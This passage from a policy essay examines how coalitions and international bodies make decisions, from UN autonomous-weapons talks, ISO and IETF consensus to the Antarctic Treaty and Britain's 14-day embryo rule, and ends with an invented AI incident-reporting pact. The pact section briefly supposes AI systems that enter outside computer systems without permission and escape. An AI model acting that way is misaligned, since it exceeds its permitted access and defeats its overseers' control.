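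Daniel Leufer of Access Now defended this approach at the EU expert group, where his organisation also had a seat. He said it had criticised the industry's dominance from inside the group and pushed for regulation and red lines. Access Now received some funding from technology companies, which shows how hard it is to find critics with no ties to the industry.

The best argument for leaving is that a company can benefit from a critic's name without changing anything. A legislator who sees human rights groups on a company-funded body may think that somebody is already dealing with the problem. In July 2020 campaigners made a similar argument in an open letter to members of Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel created to review the company's decisions about posts. The letter, published by Accountable Tech (2020), urged the members to demand real authority or publicly step down. When the board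 began work that autumn, it could overrule Facebook on individual posts but could only make recommendations on policy. In its first five decisions, in January 2021, it overruled the company four times. Members who stayed could therefore get posts restored, but they could not change how Facebook ranked posts or sold advertising.

Whether a nonprofit should join a body with a company depends on how much a voluntary body weakens the case for a law. Suppose the nonprofit in the invented coalition values a binding law at 100 and a voluntary reporting scheme at 30. Joining raises the chance of the voluntary scheme by ten percentage points, a gain of 3. If its membership also reassures legislators and lowers the chance of a law by five points, it loses 5 and should stay out. If the chance of a law falls by only one point, it loses 1 and should join. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure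 the real ones precisely, but the example shows why two sensible campaigners may disagree. A group has more to lose by joining if its country's legislature is about to act than if no law is likely.

Membership also takes staff time. Access Now wanted to put its effort into bans that governments were already considering. A small organisation that spends a year commenting on drafts can't spend that year on a campaign, while a large company has enough staff to do both.

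A body usually survives when a critic leaves. The GNI continued without EFF, and the Partnership continued without Access Now. The most demanding critics are usually the first to leave, so the remaining members may find it easier to agree on weak standards. But a resignation can correct the impression that critics approve of the body, especially if they explain exactly what went wrong, as Access Now and EFF did. EFF remained willing to work with companies after leaving the GNI, and was a member of the Partnership seven years later.

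Access Now gave the Partnership about a year, while Lyons thought change in an industry would take longer. Both could be right, but a company that wants to delay will also ask for patience. Before it joins, a campaign group can limit this problem by naming one change it wants from the companies and the date it will leave if they haven't made it.

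## Which rules keep a divided body working?

A campaign group that sets a leaving date before it joins a body is preparing for a disagreement it can't yet describe. A coalition can also prepare by agreeing, while its members are still on good terms, on how to make decisions, which disputes to leave alone, and how a member that loses an argument can put its view on record.

### The price of a veto

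Under unanimity, every member must say yes before a decision passes. Many international bodies use a slightly looser rule called consensus, under which members may stay silent but any of them can still block a decision. Both rules reassure nervous members, because nobody can commit them to anything against their will. Both also become harder to satisfy as a body grows. If each of 128 governments independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept it is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent.

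The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, make decisions by consensus. They have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

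On 16 November the parties met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating rules. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to letting observers, including the EU and campaign groups, join the debate. The governments then held most of the week's talks in private, without the observers. On the last night they had to move to a smaller room because technicians needed the hall to prepare for the opening of the world chess championship, and they continued until nearly five in the morning.

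Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries at the UN talks agreed to have a group of experts spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, since developing an instrument goes further than listing its elements, but about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to negotiate such rules failed. The experts must also work by consensus, so Russia can block the result again in 2028.

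A veto also hides what the other members think. One diplomat said that only one delegation actively opposed negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, insisted that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia (Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*). The United States was reluctant to accept a binding treaty. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on The Guardian, Britain, France, Germany and Japan were among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. While Russia blocked the talks, none of these countries had to say how much it would accept.

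The best argument for consensus is that it keeps weapons-producing countries in the negotiations. Governments that grew tired of this forum banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through separate treaties, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. But a credible threat to negotiate elsewhere makes a veto less useful, since a country that blocks one process may lose its influence over the next. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to be ready to negotiate a separate treaty on autonomous weapons.

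### Votes and rough consensus

Majority voting removes the veto. In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, but the vote could not make them negotiate. A voluntary coalition likewise cannot compel a member it outvotes.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, tries to combine voting with consensus. It defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group with a stake in the standard. Members must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but they don't need unanimity. They then vote, and a draft standard normally passes if two-thirds of the participating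 members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

The weak point is deciding who takes part and whose opposition matters. In 2007 Microsoft wanted ISO to approve its format for office documents. In Sweden, some of Microsoft's business partners joined the national committee just before it voted in favour, and the Swedish standards body later annulled the result. The format failed its first international ballot and passed the second in 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval without success.

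The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, tries to prevent this by not counting votes. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains its alternative, rough consensus. A chair should ask who can't live with design A, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it, because the second question will draw objections to A and even more to design B. For each objection, the group either changes the design or explains why it won't. Once the group has answered every objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even if some objectors are still unhappy.

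So a hundred people in favour and five against may not be enough. If the five say that a design will congest the network and nobody replies, the group has no consensus. If an engineer loses an argument and then gets a hundred colleagues to write in on his side, the chair can ask each of them for new information. If they have none, the earlier decision stands. Resnick also rejects two common ways of reaching agreement. One is for a member to give up from exhaustion, which leaves the objection unanswered. The other is for two members to each drop an objection in return for the other's silence, which leaves both faults in the design.

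This method depends heavily on the chair's judgement, although participants can appeal. It also works best when people share a purpose that lets them recognise a good answer. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, the engineers agreed that pervasive surveillance was an attack on the internet. They did not have to settle whether the surveillance was justified, because they used "attack" in a technical sense and treated the motives of the people doing the monitoring as irrelevant.

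Some objections within a political coalition are easier to answer than others. If the company in the invented coalition says it can't know all the facts within 15 days, the other members can let it file an incomplete first report. But if the church federation says that nobody is owed the truth about a near miss because it has no victim, no engineering test will show whether the federation is right. Political allies also trade concessions all the time, and a trade that would spoil a network protocol may leave both a union and a company better off.

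Suppose the company alone objects to reporting near misses. The four rules lead to different results:

| Rule | What happens to near misses |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | They stay out of the demand |
| Three votes out of four | They go in, and the company may leave |
| ISO's definition of consensus | They probably stay out while the company sustains its opposition, because it is the only developer in the group |
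| Rough consensus | They go in if the chair finds that the others have answered the company's reasons |

### Freezing a dispute

Members sometimes do better to leave a dispute undecided. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentines fired machine guns over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

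Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left all these positions unchanged. A country does not give up its own claim or recognise anyone else's by signing. Nothing it does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The rule about activities was particularly useful because Argentina no longer had to treat each British research hut as a threat to its legal case. The two countries could share the continent without agreeing about who owned it, and both stayed in the treaty even when they went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

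A freeze is easier to maintain while the disputed thing isn't worth much. When mining in Antarctica began to look possible, the parties spent years negotiating rules for it. They signed a convention in 1988, but it never took effect because Australia and France turned against it. In 1991 they agreed to ban mining instead, which meant they didn't have to decide who would collect royalties.

A coalition can copy Article IV by declaring that nothing a member does inside it counts as a concession on an excluded subject. That would let the union work with the company on incident reports without weakening its case against automation. But the company can keep selling automation meanwhile, and many of the jobs may be gone by the time the members return to the dispute. The Council of Europe's exemption for national security has a similar drawback, since governments can keep expanding the exempt AI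 systems. The EU's code for AI developers avoids a freeze by letting a company accept one chapter and refuse another.

### Putting disagreement on record

After the Bletchley summit, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an expert adviser for the second edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The countries included China, India, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Ukraine. The US government had supported the first edition but did not back the second.

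The advisers comment on drafts but can't veto a sentence. The writers consider their comments, use them "where appropriate", and have full discretion over the text. They make no policy recommendations, and the text carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, the contributors or the governments that supported it. A government can therefore back the work without accepting all its findings, which probably helps explain how so many rivals could support it.

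The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically, so contributors who disagree didn't have to accept a single forecast. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, his co-author on the subject, was a senior adviser. Eli Lifland, who expects much faster change, was an informal reviewer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also reviewed the text. The report covers fewer topics than the 2025 edition, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks at the frontier.

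A range of scenarios represents uncertainty honestly, but a minister can't see from it which experts expect which outcome. A signed dissent shows this, makes the majority answer an argument in public, and gives the dissenter a reason to stay until the end. However, opponents can quote the dissent against the whole document.

### Britain's 14-day limit

A British committee that published signed dissents produced a rule that has lasted for decades. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into the new techniques. Some of its 16 members thought a human embryo deserved protection from the moment of fertilisation, while others thought that what doctors would learn could justify research on very early embryos.

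The committee reported in 1984. It asked how the law should treat embryos and declined to say when a person begins. Most members supported research under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation, with criminal penalties for exceeding that limit. At about 15 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock accepted that another number was possible, but she wanted one that people could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying, "Everyone can count up to 14." Three members signed a dissent against all embryo research, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

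Opponents contested the result. In 1985 a large majority of the MPs who voted supported a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. In 1990 the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the 14-day limit became law. People who believed every embryo deserved protection lost that vote, but the Act limited what scientists could do, excused anyone with a conscientious objection from taking part, and left its opponents free to keep campaigning. They could live under the law while believing it was wrong, which is much less than Rawls's overlapping consensus requires.

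Parliament also created a body to apply the law, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and the courts could settle cases that nobody had foreseen. The Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but scientists make a cloned embryo without fertilising an egg. An anti-abortion group argued in court that the Act therefore didn't cover cloning. Parliament quickly passed a separate ban on placing cloned embryos in a woman, and in 2003 Britain's highest court ruled that the 1990 Act also covered cloned embryos. Warnock's committee could leave a philosophical question open partly because Britain already had institutions to settle legal disputes.

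The limit also restricted scientists very little until 2016, because no laboratory had come close to keeping a human embryo alive for 14 days. That year two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and some researchers began to want a longer limit.

The 14-day limit still stands in British law. The HFEA has recommended extending it, and supporters of an extension hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. A review of the rule was still under way in early December 2026 (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research*). The main international society of stem cell researchers relaxed its own 14-day guideline in May 2021 (Genetic Literacy Project, *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed*, 2021), but countries usually still permit research only up to day 14 (Hunt, *New breakthroughs may bring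 us closer to gene-edited babies*, 2026).

### The cloning ban that nearly every state wanted

The United Nations started with more agreement than Warnock had. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, or making a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo for medical research and then destroy it.

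Costa Rica's draft convention, supported by the United States and dozens of other countries, would have banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning. Belgium's competing draft would have banned reproductive cloning everywhere but let each state choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate therapeutic cloning. The debate reported in the United Nations' *Some Delegates Favour Convention Imposing Total Ban* (2004) shows why neither side gave way.

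Costa Rica thought the Belgian compromise would have tolerated the deliberate creation and destruction of human embryos. Its foreign minister also argued that research cloning would help unscrupulous scientists clone a baby, so he doubted that a narrow ban would achieve even the goal both sides shared. Britain, which allowed therapeutic cloning, said it would neither negotiate nor sign a total ban. Belgium warned that other countries with advanced laboratories would stay out too, and those were the countries where someone might clone a human.

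Because almost everyone wanted a treaty against reproductive cloning, supporters of a total ban could hold it back in the hope that the others would give up therapeutic cloning to get it. Singapore's representative complained of an "all-or-nothing attitude". As a concession, China dropped its objection to including rules on therapeutic cloning in the treaty. But Britain and its allies preferred no treaty to a total ban, so the ban's supporters gained nothing by holding back the narrower treaty.

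To avoid a divisive vote, the negotiators gave up on a treaty in November 2004 and decided to write a declaration instead, but the vote on the declaration was divisive too. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted it, asking states to ban every kind of human cloning in so far as it conflicts with human dignity and "the protection of human life". The United Nations record shows 84 votes for, 34 against and 37 abstentions, with 36 countries absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members supported the declaration, even though it was not binding.

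The wording could be read in several ways. South Africa's representative thought this was deliberate, but Britain feared that "human life" would include embryos. Countries are more likely to sign an ambiguous text when each side can expect to keep its own reading, but after four years of argument few delegates trusted the other side's reading.

Opinions about cloning don't fully explain the votes, because some governments separated what they thought right from what they were willing to impose on everyone, as Warnock's majority had done. Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the declaration because it lacked consensus. France had also banned both but had co-sponsored the Belgian draft.

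The comparison with Britain has limits, because Parliament could outvote the opponents of research and enforce the result, while a UN treaty binds only the states that join it. A smaller group of governments did reach a treaty in 1998, when members of the Council of Europe agreed to ban cloning human beings but left each country to define "human being". The Netherlands could therefore sign and declare that the term meant people who had been born. The UN's failure has done less damage than many feared, since nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child and many countries ban reproductive cloning.

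### A one-page agreement

The union, the church federation, the nonprofit and the company want a law on incident reporting. Their agreement could read as follows.

1. *Demand.* The law should require every developer of frontier AI to report a serious incident to a public authority within 15 days of discovering it. An incident is serious if an AI system contributes to a death or to an injury that needs hospital treatment, or if it enters an outside computer system without permission. The second kind counts even during a test and even if it harms nobody. The first report may be incomplete, and the authority may keep security details confidential.
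2. *Excluded topics.* The coalition takes no position on automation, limits on training, compensation for victims or the likelihood of a catastrophe. Members may campaign on these subjects in their own names, including against one another. Nobody may cite this agreement as a concession on any of them.
3. *Reasons.* Joint statements set out the demand without reasons. Each member may publish its own.
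4. *Members' conduct.* Until the law exists, a member that develops AI reports its own serious incidents to the coalition's chair within 15 days. If it fails to do so, the chair suspends its vote and removes its name from joint statements until it publishes a full account.
5. *New cases.* If members disagree about what the demand covers, the chair, a retired judge whom all four have chosen, asks who can't live with each answer and why, and replies to every objection in writing. If they still disagree after 14 days, they vote, and the view of all but one of the voting members prevails. The member who loses may attach a signed dissent. Only a unanimous vote can change the demand.
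6. *Bills.* The coalition supports a bill that meets the whole demand. It supports a weaker one only if all members agree. Any member may support a weaker bill in its own name after giving the others 14 days' notice.
7. *Review.* The agreement ends after 12 months, or when the demand becomes law, unless every member renews it.
8. *Exit.* A member may leave with 14 days' notice and say why. The others then stop using its name.

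The demand takes longest to negotiate, because the members have to discuss the escaped agent before they sign. The nonprofit gets a rule that covers that case, and in return the company gets confidentiality for security details and time to complete its reports. If the company can't accept this, the others should find out now, before a legislator quotes the joint letter back to them. The review clause also has a drawback, because it gives any member a yearly chance to end the coalition.

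### A scandal at the company

Four months later, a newspaper reveals that the company's hospital system recommended the wrong dose of a drug. Two patients spent a week in intensive care. The company had known for 40 days and told nobody.

The members don't need to argue about whether this was serious. The union can publish its nurses' accounts the same afternoon, and the church federation can call for compensation, because each kept the right to speak for itself. The chair suspends the company without a vote, which matters because the other three members would be tempted to forgive a useful ally. In the earlier example, the company's signature raised a legislator's confidence in the bill from 60 to 82 per cent, and the other members have now lost that signature.

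The remaining members may lose more than that, since opponents will say the coalition made the company look good while it was hiding an accident. The members can make a strong argument in reply, because the company broke a promise that no court could enforce, and that is a good reason to want a law. But each member has to make this argument separately, because their joint statements contain no reasons, and three similar press releases will probably get less attention than one joint release.

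The agreement did not help uncover the accident. The members depended on a newspaper for that, just as the Electronic Frontier Foundation had depended on Snowden to learn what its partners could not tell it. The coalition's members could have demanded an outside auditor with access to the company's records, though the company might then have refused to join.

### A bill with half the demand

Suppose instead that there is no scandal, and in the eighth month a senator introduces a rival bill. It requires reports within 15 days, but only of incidents that kill or injure someone. The company likes it, and the union and the church federation get most of what they wanted. The nonprofit gets almost nothing, because the bill doesn't cover systems that escape but do no harm.

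Members can calculate correctly and still disagree about whether to hold out for the full bill or settle for the half bill. Suppose the legislature will pass only one law on the subject, and the full bill has a 30 per cent chance of passing if the members hold out for it, while the half bill has an 80 per cent chance if they support it. The union and the nonprofit both value the full bill at 100, so holding out is worth 30 to each. The union values the half bill at 80, so settling is worth 64 to it. The nonprofit values the half bill at only 10, so settling is worth 8. With these odds, a member that values the full bill at 100 should hold out if it values the half bill at less than 37.5.

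The agreement lets the nonprofit veto only the use of the coalition's name. The union, the church federation and the company can each support the half bill after two weeks, while the coalition as a whole stays silent. The nonprofit would have been foolish to sign if a majority could endorse the half bill in everyone's name. But if the other members needed its consent to support a weaker bill, it could hold them back, as the supporters of a total cloning ban did at the UN.

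The senator may have written the bill to divide them, and no clause in their agreement can prevent that. But the notice period gives the nonprofit two weeks to propose an amendment, such as one requiring confidential reports of escaped systems. The union and the church federation lose little by supporting it. The company accepted the same duty when it signed the agreement, and if it lobbies against the amendment, its partners can consider that when they decide whether to renew the agreement.
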